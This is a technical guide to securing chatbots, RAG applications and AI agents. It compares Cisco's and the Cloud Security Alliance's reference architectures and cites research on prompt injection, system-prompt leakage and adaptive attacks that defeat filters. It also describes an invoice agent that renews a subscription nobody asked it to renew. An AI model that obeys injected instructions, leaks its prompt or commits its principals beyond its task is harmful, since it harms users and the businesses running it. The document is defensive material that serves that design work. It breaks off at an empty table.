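# Security reference architectures for chatbots, retrieval-augmented generation and AI agents

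## Trust boundaries in applications built on language models

A security reference architecture describes a system's components, the connections between them and the controls on those connections, and developers adapt it to their own products. Applications built on large language models need such descriptions because the model's output depends on all the text it receives, and strangers often write some of that text. These applications fall into roughly three kinds. A chatbot passes a user's messages to a model and displays the replies. An application with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) first fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. In an agent, a model chooses a series of steps, such as searching a database or sending an email, to reach a goal.

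Most of the security work happens at trust boundaries, the points where data or authority needs a check because it is passing between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust. Some published blueprints place filters (rules or classifiers that block harmful-looking text) at every boundary, while others rely on permissions outside the model.

### One request and the four boundaries it crosses

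Suppose an employee asks a company assistant to find out why a supplier's order is late and email the reason to the warehouse manager. The message goes to the orchestrator, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, reads its output and carries out the actions specified there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls roughly the same layer a harness. *Securing LLM Backed Systems* (Lee and Voicu, 2024), a guide from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, points out that nearly all of the model's inputs and outputs pass through the orchestrator, which makes it the obvious place to forward the user's identity.

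The orchestrator first searches the retrieval store. This is often a vector database, which holds each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning and returns the passages closest to the question. The orchestrator sends the query and the employee's identity across this **retrieval boundary** and receives passages back. An authorization check, performed by ordinary software outside the model, decides whether a given identity may read certain data or take a certain action. It can determine whether the employee may read a passage, but not who wrote it. If the store contains the supplier's last email, that email is untrusted data because an outsider wrote it, even if the employee is entitled to read it.

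Next the orchestrator fills the context window, which is all the text the model reads for one response. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's message, the retrieved passages and a list of available tools. The orchestrator sends all of this to the model endpoint, an interface that the company hosts itself or rents from a supplier. Company data leaves at the **endpoint boundary**, and nobody can fully predict the text that comes back.

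The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a structured request for the orchestrator to run a function. For example, it may ask to send an email, with the recipient and body as arguments. The call has no effect until the orchestrator runs it. At the **tool-call boundary**, software decides whether to treat the model's text as a command. It can check that the task requires this tool and that the recipient is a colleague, and it can supply some arguments itself. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, which draws on the security firm's testing work, recommends that application code look up values such as the user's ID rather than let the model choose them.

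If the orchestrator goes ahead, the mail server receives the request and a credential, and acts. Authority crosses this **action boundary**, and the effect may be hard to undo. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be permissible, so each component would let the payment through. But renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment.

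### No boundary inside the model

All four checks are in the software around the model. Lee and Voicu write that models themselves "do not provide any trust boundaries." A model receives its context window as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes a likely continuation from the whole sequence. Only role labels separate the system prompt, the employee's question and the supplier's email. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over retrieved text. This training makes models likely to follow that order, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that they will.

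*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how role labels affect a model's internal activations. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening in one open-weight model. For text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers assigned an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role under correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labeled as user text. Style therefore affected the classification more than the label did. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion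 was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

A system prompt therefore cannot enforce a permission. OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software risks, gives the example of a banking chatbot whose system prompt sets a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. The model may not follow that instruction, so the payment service should enforce the limit. OWASP concludes in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that developers should neither keep secrets in a system prompt nor use one as a security control. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested 363 models and got 296 of them to disclose a random code that the system prompt included an instruction to protect. Each disclosure shows only that the system prompt's priority over other input failed at least once, but one failure is enough to expose a secret.

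### Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it as the user, as when a customer got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a new vehicle for one dollar. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as when a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that people now confuse it with jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into saying something its maker forbids. Developers who make that mistake tend to dismiss prompt injection as a problem that only embarrasses the model's vendor.

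Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old weakness of websites in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text. Parameterized queries solve this problem. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database never interprets that value as an instruction, whatever it contains.

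The UK National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the similarity between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads engineers into expecting the same fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains that a database treats instructions and data differently by design, while a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to ignore commands in them, but both methods try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

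*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a definition that shows where the equivalence breaks. A system separates commands from data if its trusted software has a function, prov, that assigns every input to one class or the other, under three conditions:

- The class depends on an authenticated channel or a fixed property of the representation, and never on a reading of the content.
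- Software can check the class before anything executes, and an attacker's input cannot alter it.
- No input in the data class can cause an operation reserved for commands.

A parameterized query meets all three requirements. An orchestrator can meet the first two because it can track which passage came from the supplier's email. A language model fails the third because, once the passage enters the context window, its label is only one of many influences on the output, and Ye and colleagues found that its influence is weak.

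*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims a mathematical proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented where instructions and data share one representational space without enforced separation. Even if the proof is correct, it covers only present architectures, and different ones might avoid the problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidates, including typed regions of the context window and blocks that the model could read but never obey. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that separation would still leave a gap, because false data can corrupt a tool call without containing any instruction. For example, an agent might copy an attacker's account number from a forged invoice into a payment.

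Models have since become much harder to inject. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, posting as simonw, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, by adapting their attacks to each defense. By contrast, Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, reports a public challenge in which 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and a test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in a coding tool with its automatic safety mode on. Anthropic, which makes the models, commissioned the second test. Willison wants independent confirmation and still advises against any deployment where one successful injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right to me as design as well as caution, because failed attacks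 lower the estimated risk, but an attacker can keep trying, and permissions still have to limit the damage when an attempt succeeds.

### Confused deputies and least privilege

David C suggests instead comparing a language model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. An example is a mail assistant that forwards a contract from its owner's inbox because a stranger asked for it by email. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable," so the designer has to limit the damage that confusion can cause.

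Applications usually enforce trust boundaries through least privilege, which gives each component only the access its current task needs. An assistant that summarizes public product reviews, for example, gets no function for changing account settings. For a language model, the right amount of access changes with what it has just read. NCC Group's rule is to trust a model no more than the author of its least trusted input. The rule also applies to later steps. If a malicious review plants an instruction in the model's summary, and the summary stays in the conversation, the model bases its next response on contaminated text.

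NCC Group also warns against giving the model broad authority and checking each call afterwards, because a developer who forgets one check creates a vulnerability. It prefers to send every call through the application's normal interface with the user's own session token, which the surrounding code attaches. A call without a valid session then fails by default. This stops a user from reaching administrator functions through the model, but it would not stop the attack through the supplier's email in the example above, because the injected instruction would run with the employee's valid session.

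### Two quick tests of a design

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for that situation. A system is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The company assistant has all three: internal documents, the supplier's email and the email tool. The test is good for finding combinations of tools that look harmless individually. It counts any way of moving private data to a place an attacker can read as exfiltration, including making a web request, loading an image or showing a link for the user to click. As Willison has acknowledged, the trifecta covers only theft. It can miss an agent that deletes records on a stranger's instruction, because that agent may never send anything out.

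Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and widens it. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties requires supervision through human approval or another reliable form of validation. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), run somewhere with no sensitive data, such as a test environment (removing B), or either write only to trusted recipients or wait for a person to check the draft (restricting C). Each of these restrictions prevents the theft of the inbox but gives up something people want from an email assistant. An agent may also change configuration partway through a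 task, for instance by browsing the web first and then permanently losing outside communication before it opens internal systems.

Including state changes extends the rule to deletions and payments. Willison welcomed this but objected, in an addition to his post, that an agent combining untrusted input with the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Meta says that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or misinformation in its answers, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Blind confirmation is a serious problem because the rule relies on human approval for every agent that needs all three properties. Willison reports a study Anthropic published in 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for its automated alternative, but that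 alone is unlikely to explain such a low figure.

### What each kind of application adds

| Application | Boundaries present | Who can supply an injection | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Endpoint | The user | The system prompt and the chatbot's own replies |
| RAG application | Endpoint, retrieval | The user and anyone who can get a document into the store | Also the documents retrieved for that user |
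| Agent | Endpoint, tool call, action, and usually retrieval | The user and the author of anything a tool returns | Also whatever the tools and credentials allow |

The main potential attacker of a plain chatbot is its own user, who gains little from an attack unless the developer has put a secret in the prompt or the business honors what the chatbot promises. Retrieval adds text from people who never log in. A RAG application can complete the trifecta even without tools, because a reply displayed in the user's browser can contain an image or link that sends data out. In the 2025 EchoLeak case, an outside email in Microsoft 365 Copilot's retrieval data could leak information this way.

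An agent adds the tool-call and action boundaries and crosses them repeatedly, using each result to choose its next step. David C proposes estimating the damage from an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

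## Two published reference architectures: filters at every crossing, or permissions outside the model

Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, wrote a set of secure designs for chatbots, RAG applications and agents, now published online as Cisco's *AI security reference architectures*. The Cloud Security Alliance guide by Lee and Voicu, published in August 2024, covers RAG applications, agents and systems that write and run their own code, but has no separate design for a plain chatbot. Both recommend using filters and restricting what the model can reach, but Cisco puts a filter at nearly every crossing, while Lee and Voicu leave authorization to software outside the model and treat filters as a backup.

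### Cisco's numbered threat points

Cisco's diagrams number the points where threats commonly arise: four in a chatbot, four in a RAG application and five in an agent.

| Point | Threat | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | Untrusted user input | Filter on requests |
| Chatbot 2 | Misaligned model | Safety and security tests of the model |
| Chatbot 3 | Prompt injection that overrides or extracts the system prompt | Filter on requests |
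| Chatbot 4 | Unvalidated output | Filter on responses |
| RAG 1 | Untrusted user input | Filter on requests |
| RAG 2 | Misaligned model | Safety and security tests of the model |
| RAG 3 | Indirect prompt injection through untrusted documents | Document scanning |
| RAG 4 | Unvalidated output | Filter on responses |
| Agent 1 | Untrusted user input | Filter on requests |
| Agent 2 | Misaligned model | Safety and security tests of the model |
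| Agent 3 | Tools that run with privileges | Filter on tool inputs, least privilege |
| Agent 4 | Untrusted tool responses | Filter on tool outputs |
| Agent 5 | Unvalidated output | Filter on responses |

A misaligned model behaves in ways its developer does not intend. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a company's own examples, can cause misalignment by weakening the model's original safety training. Cisco therefore recommends testing a model before choosing it and again after fine-tuning.

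The written advice goes beyond filters. A RAG application should have read-only access to its database, with limits for each application and each user. An agent's tools should run in containers with few privileges, and people should approve actions that need elevated ones. Filters still dominate, however. Cisco lists remedies for 13 specific threats to agents, and input filtering comes first for six of them, including data exfiltration and manipulated actions.

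Under this design, a filter would scan the supplier's email from the earlier example before it entered the retrieval store. If that filter missed an injection, a second would inspect the model's tool call, and a third would inspect the reply to the employee.

### The Alliance's components and principles

Lee and Voicu describe five components that come with a language model: the orchestrator, vector databases, a cache of earlier replies, validators (their word for filters) and the pipeline that trains and deploys models. They base their recommendations on five principles:

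- A business should judge how far a process can depend on unreliable output before giving it to a model.
- Software outside the model makes and enforces every authorization decision.
- The wider system, never the model, checks who the user is.
- Designers should assume that jailbreaking and prompt injection are always feasible.
- Every component gets least privilege.

If injection is always feasible, an attacker can obtain any permission that the model can grant. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant for her recent orders, and the model writes a database query to find them. Lee and Voicu advise letting the model fill in only part of the query, such as a date range. The orchestrator adds a condition that restricts the results to her account, and the database login can read but not write. An attacker who fully controls the model could pick a strange date range but could not fetch another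 customer's orders.

Caching can easily undo this protection. If a finance director asks about salaries and the cache stores the reply, an employee who later asks a similar question may receive that reply without an authorization check. Lee and Voicu recommend not caching replies that draw on restricted data. Cisco lists response caching as a component of chatbots and RAG applications but does not associate any threat with it.

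Lee and Voicu call validation "a secondary layer of protection." They want the primary protection to be deterministic, meaning the same input always leads to the same decision. They also note that a validator built on another language model can add a noticeable delay.

### Shared advice and different priorities

Both blueprints call for least privilege and human approval of sensitive actions, and both keep credentials away from the model. Lee and Voicu further specify that the orchestrator should write the approval message the user sees, because a model under an attacker's influence could describe a deletion as something harmless. They also have the orchestrator send the user's identity to other services through a separate channel outside the context window.

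Cisco's *Secure your AI chatbots and AI agents* calls the reference architectures "vendor-agnostic." The same page advertises AI Defense, a product line whose AI Firewall and Runtime Protection inspect prompts and replies. Cisco's commercial interest may help explain the emphasis on filters, but it does not make the advice wrong. The designs require no particular product, and a company could follow the sections on access control without buying a filter.

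Two of Cisco's recommendations are technically weak. One is to put a filter in front of the chatbot to keep its system prompt hidden. OWASP's advice to leave secrets out of the prompt is safer, because a leak then reveals little. The other is to have the agent, or a second language model, check that every step of a plan came from an authorized source. The orchestrator can record where each passage came from, whereas a second model would have to infer the origin from text that the attacker may have partly written.

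In other respects Cisco's blueprint is more complete. Lee and Voicu concentrate on authorization, while Cisco covers biased answers, factual errors and off-topic replies, which matter to anyone running a public chatbot and which an authorization check cannot detect. NCC Group argues that many organizations confuse content filtering with secure design, and a reader who took only the diagrams from Cisco's page could easily make that mistake.

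Like the session tokens described earlier, the Alliance's authorization checks cannot stop an injection that uses permissions the user already has. In Lee and Voicu's example, an email tells the model to delete the user's messages, and the orchestrator deletes them. Preventing this requires narrowing the permissions for each task, isolating untrusted text, or adding an approval step that people take seriously.

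Both texts have aged. Cisco recommends encrypting the vector database at rest (while in storage) but says none of the common platforms supports this. The page is undated, but its example of a model that favors recent text is GPT-3.5-turbo, so developers should check the encryption claim against their supplier's current documentation. Lee and Voicu say agent frameworks are in their infancy and expect to revise that part of their guide. In the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2024), Lee warned that today's best practice would probably become outdated.

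### The arithmetic of a good filter

Suppose a filter stops 99% of injection attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. The probability that the filter stops all of *n* attempts is 0.99^*n*. For 100 attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 1 − 0.366 = 0.634, or about 63%

A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts has the same 63% chance of letting at least one through over 1,000 attempts. An automated attacker can easily make that many unless something limits the rate.

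Filters also block honest users. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a filter blocks 1,000 of every 100,000 honest requests. If the same traffic contains ten attacks, fewer than one in 100 blocked requests is an attack, even if the filter catches all ten. Staff who review those blocks will soon expect each one to be a mistake.

Adding a second filter of the same quality helps less if both filters miss the same attacks, which may well happen when they are trained on similar examples. If their errors were independent, the two filters together would let through only one attempt in 10,000. That would cut the 63% to about 1%, but it would also block nearly 2,000 honest requests.

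The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful. An attacker who sends one blocked message 100 times achieves little and does worse than the formula predicts, while one who learns from each failure does better.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against that kind of opponent. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers had mostly tested defenses on fixed collections of old attacks. A defense can pass such a test by recognizing those particular attacks. They instead used automated attackers with a large computing budget, which proposed texts, scored the system's responses and revised the most promising texts. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

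Four of the 12 defenses were filters. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents working with email, banking and similar tools, where some tool results contain injections. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. These figures measure how often a persistent attacker eventually succeeded, not the share of individual attempts that got through. The attacker could see the detector's confidence score, which an outsider normally could not. But on a selected set of scenarios and defenses, human competitors with less information together succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

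Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector strict enough to block them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues report that combinations of several detectors failed too, which suggests that stacked filters don't make independent mistakes.

The same tests covered spotlighting, a way of marking untrusted text in the prompt. Cisco recommends it for any RAG application whose documents do not all come from trusted sources. In the version Cisco describes, the orchestrator puts a special character between all the words of a retrieved document, and the prompt tells the model never to obey instructions in text marked this way. This takes one line of code and a few extra sentences in the prompt. But the mark is only another label in the context window, and the model may ignore it. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's fixed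 attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against a related technique that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

### Newer results from 2026

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against a much more limited attacker, who learns only whether an injection worked and gets six rounds of revision for each target. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, the fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Switching from the fixed to the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's filter. The results depended heavily on the underlying model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard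 in 4.6% of cases. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases with no defense installed, so almost any filter would have looked effective.

With no attack present, PIGuard and Protect AI's filter cut the share of tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless content that the agents needed.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. In some, the user gave the action and every detail, such as a new postal address. In others, the user asked the agent to complete a to-do list on a web page. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard failed in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. When the user lets a document determine the action, an attacker's request can look like ordinary content, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions has little to detect.

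Three of the defenses that restrict the agent's actions did better, with failure rates at or below 11% for every kind of task. Progent and DRIFT derive a policy or plan from the user's request and restrict tool calls to it, while ROPE checks where sensitive arguments came from. Progent and ROPE reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, but DRIFT reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Permissions can therefore reduce usefulness as much as filters do, depending on the design.

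These results support the Alliance's ranking, but there is less evidence for permissions than against filters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes injection in agents with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem." It also warns that researchers had tested action-level defenses mainly on fixed attacks, the same practice that made filters look strong. Ma and colleagues partly fill that gap, but six rounds is few, and a more patient attacker might do better.

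In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how well current models resist prompt injection without an outside filter. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. A group of 16 cooperating AI agents had up to 320 attempts at each scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after 320. Three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, resisted in 1%. Resistance to harmful requests might be higher, because the models had no reason to refuse these harmless actions as dangerous.

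If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Gemini's 87% resistance after 150 attempts would imply about 74% after 320. The measured figure was 66%, which suggests that the attackers improved over time, although 100 scenarios is a small sample. The attackers' ability also mattered. When older Gemini Flash models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of resistance to attackers stronger than the one tested.

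Kurakin and colleagues ran one small comparison with Google's outside defenses switched on. Their attack broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts per scenario. The tasks, attacker and budget all differed from the main experiment, so the result cannot show how much the filters contributed.

### Filters as an added layer

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Most attackers lack the patience and computing budget of a research team. Someone who plants an injection in an email may get only a few tries and little feedback, but an attacker can practice in private against a filter that anyone can download.

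Filters also address problems that permissions cannot. No authorization check will stop a customer-service chatbot from insulting a customer or inventing a refund policy, since the chatbot needs no special access to do either. Lee and Voicu recommend validators as a second line of defense when a user accidentally pastes a credit card number into a prompt or a reply contains personal data. Nobody is trying to evade the filter in these cases, so its average accuracy is a fair guide to how well it will perform.

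Both blueprints recommend rate limits, which make a filter more valuable by reducing the number of attempts. With ten attempts instead of 100, the chance that at least one gets past the 99% filter falls from 63% to just under 10%. But the limit has to cover every route into the context window, because restricting an employee's messages doesn't limit how many emails an outsider can send.

Permissions also affect how strict a filter needs to be. If a missed injection could empty a bank account, the developer has to block anything doubtful and accept the lost work that Ma and colleagues measured. The developer can let more doubtful text through, and so block fewer legitimate requests, when the worst outcome is a misleading summary.

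## A customer-service chatbot and its model endpoint

A furniture retailer's website has a chatbot that answers general questions, such as how returns work, from the retailer's internal documents. It uses tools to answer specific questions, such as the price of a particular sofa. It can also file a return, schedule an installation or cancel an order. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to compare three ways of limiting what a customer's message can do. Because the chatbot has retrieval and tools, it crosses all four boundaries and is really a small agent.

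The retailer's staff write the documents, so a prompt injection in them is unlikely, and the retailer could probably trace one to the employee responsible. This is true only if the retrieval store excludes product reviews, which anyone can write. The main danger is the customer's message. A customer may try to change someone else's order, or get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and post a screenshot. The customer can also be the victim. An attacker may persuade her to paste in a prompt that fetches her data and leaks it through a link or image.

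Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the largest problem to be keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture. That ranking holds only if the order system checks permissions properly. If it doesn't, strangers could read each other's orders, which is much worse than someone sharing a screenshot of an off-topic answer.

### A topic classifier

The first design puts a classifier in front of the model to decide whether each message is about furniture. The chatbot refuses any message that isn't. This will cause some false refusals but otherwise reduce the chatbot's usefulness only slightly.

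The classifier accepts or rejects each message as a whole, so an attacker can attach an off-topic request to a relevant one. A customer can ask for a sofa's width and a rude poem about the retailer in the same message, and the classifier may let both through because half the message is relevant. If the classifier is itself a language model, the message can also contain a prompt injection aimed at it. Any message that passes reaches the main model, which still has all its tools.

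### Choosing from a fixed list of actions

In the second design, the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of several predefined actions. It never receives the result. Suppose a customer asks whether her sofa has shipped:

1. The orchestrator sends the model her message and the list of actions.
2. The model returns the name of one action, "show order status."
3. The orchestrator confirms that this action is on the list and runs it.
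4. The orchestrator inserts the result into a prewritten reply and displays it.

Suppose someone at the delivery company types "cancel this order" into the delivery notes. The orchestrator fetches that text in step 3, after the model has made its only choice. No later model call includes the text, so it cannot affect any action, even if the model has no resistance to injection. A developer can accidentally remove this protection by having the orchestrator save the displayed reply in the conversation history and send that history to the model with the customer's next message, since the history would then include the delivery note.

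For the retailer, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a version that compares each message with a list of requests an honest customer might make. The system turns the message and each listed request into vectors, *u* and *v*, that represent their meaning, and measures the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. If the best score is high enough, the system runs the request. The chatbot therefore turns away reasonable requests that the developers did not anticipate. An attacker can craft a message whose vector resembles that of a listed request, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues presume that every request on the list is safe to run. That assumption is reasonable for store hours but less so for cancellations, because a customer could be tricked into pasting a prompt that cancels her real order. Before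 an action like that, the orchestrator should show her the order and a confirmation button.

### Removing the customer's message before the reply

A prewritten reply can be clumsy, and the retailer may want the model to summarize or format a result. The third design, context minimization, allows this with two model calls. In the first, the model turns the customer's message into a structured request, such as one for the price of a certain sofa. The orchestrator looks up the price, then makes a second call that contains only the request and the result. If the original message also told the chatbot to promise a 90% discount, the model no longer has that instruction when it writes the reply.

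If the request may contain free text, a customer can still try to make the first call copy the discount instruction into it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyze this problem for a medical chatbot whose first call summarizes the patient's symptoms. One remedy is to remove the summary as well, but then the reply cannot respond to anything the patient described. The other is to restrict the summary to fixed fields with no free text, which they say prevents it from carrying an injection. For the furniture chatbot, those fields would be a product code from the catalog and a question type from a short list.

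This makes the chatbot less helpful. A customer who asks whether a sofa will fit through her 80-centimeter door gets the sofa's dimensions but no answer, unless the developers included a field for door width.

Unlike the action-selector, context minimization shows the model the lookup's result. This is acceptable for a price from the retailer's own database but not for the delivery note, because the second call would then contain the note's instruction. The second call should therefore have no tools, and its reply should not contain links that the orchestrator did not supply.

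The case study is a theoretical analysis and includes no attack tests. This matters little for the action-selector, because the argument for it depends on which text reaches which model call, and a developer can check that in the code. But without tests, the topic classifier's error rates are unknown.

### Whose order is it?

None of the three designs determines which orders a customer may see. If the order tool takes a customer number as an argument and the model fills it in from the chat, a customer can type someone else's number and the tool will return that person's name, address and purchases. This can happen without any injection, because a customer number doesn't prove that the person typing it owns the account.

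The shop assistant that Lee and Voicu describe avoids this because the orchestrator, not the model, restricts each query to the customer's account. The retailer can do the same through the login session. When the customer logs in, the website records on the server which account the session belongs to. The orchestrator takes the account from that record for each order lookup, so the tool doesn't need a customer number from the model.

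Customers with several orders still need to say which one they mean, so the tool may accept an order number. The order service must check that the order belongs to the session's account. It should return the same response for another customer's order as for one that doesn't exist, so an attacker cannot use the chatbot to discover valid order numbers.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say the system could also ask the customer for credentials when the chatbot attempts an action such as a return. She should enter them on a login page, because a password typed into the chat enters the context window, the conversation log and probably the supplier's systems. The model may be given her name for a friendlier greeting, but Lee and Voicu advise that no other system should accept identity information from the context window as proof of who she is.

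### Harmful statements and unauthorized actions

The one-dollar car offer mentioned earlier came from a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot in 2023. The chatbot had no way to sell a car, so the offer only embarrassed the dealership. If the chatbot had been able to create sales contracts, the dealership would have needed its sales system to reject a one-dollar price, whatever the chatbot had agreed to.

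In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had traveled. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the information and ordered it to compensate him. Neither an authorization check nor an injection filter would have prevented the wrong answer, because the chatbot had not exceeded any permission and the customer had asked an honest question.

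Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design for answering questions about medicines in which the model finds the relevant parts of a drug's leaflet and the chatbot displays them word for word. An airline or retailer could do the same with its refund policy. The displayed text would always be genuine, but the model could still select the wrong passage or leave out an important exception.

### What the supplier receives

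Every request to a hosted model sends the supplier everything in the context window. Many endpoints don't keep the conversation between calls, so the orchestrator sends the earlier messages again each time. If a customer gives her address in her first message, the supplier may receive it ten times in a ten-message conversation.

The contract and the particular endpoint's settings determine how long the supplier keeps this text, who may read it and whether it may be used for training. The retailer should check each of these points, including any separate terms for logs kept to detect abuse.

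It can also send the supplier less data. An order tool can return "arriving Thursday" instead of the full record with an address and phone number. With the action-selector and a prewritten reply, the supplier receives no order data except what the customer types.

The retailer's own logs need the same care. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the coding tool Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub access token in the body of a response. Any system that logged those responses in full also stored a working credential.

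### Keys and spending limits

The retailer's software identifies itself to the supplier with an API key, a secret string that authorizes requests and charges them to the retailer's account. The key has to stay on the server, because any visitor can extract a key from a web page or mobile app.

Criminals steal these keys to run models at someone else's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes attacks that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant investigated. In one, a thief supplying a resale service made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, though some took keys from public code repositories.

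A thief with the key bypasses the chatbot, including its topic classifier and per-customer message limit. The spending limit therefore has to apply at the supplier or at a gateway that holds the real key. At roughly $125,000 an hour, the theft described above would have reached a $2,000 daily cap in about a minute, assuming the supplier enforced the cap without delay. An alert is weaker than a cap because someone has to notice it, and one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger alerts.

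Once the cap is reached, the chatbot stops working for everyone, and an attacker could use up the budget on purpose. Limiting each customer's messages makes this harder through the website. Giving each application its own key and budget keeps an attack on the chatbot from shutting down the retailer's other systems.

### Gateways and the separation of customers

Companies that use several models often send all requests through a gateway. The gateway stores the suppliers' keys, manages users' permissions, forwards prompts and replies, and tracks costs, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. This makes it a good place to enforce limits, but also a valuable target. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 internet-facing installations of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, and found that nearly one in ten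 accepted a default master key or required no login. Keeping the gateway off the public internet and replacing the default key would have prevented most of this exposure.

If a software company runs chatbots for several retailers through one gateway, each retailer needs its own keys, budget, logs and retrieval store. All of them still depend on the gateway's permission checks. ITPro reports two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway, both since fixed. One let a user with read-only access take over the gateway, and the other let any user redirect requests to an outside server and capture the model suppliers' keys. Separate gateways would confine such a failure to one retailer, but the company would have more installations to maintain.

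### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a poisoned version of LiteLLM through the project's official release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been public since May. The table combines that account with details from *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) and adds, for each step, a control that would probably have interrupted it.

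| Date | What happened | Control |
|---|---|---|
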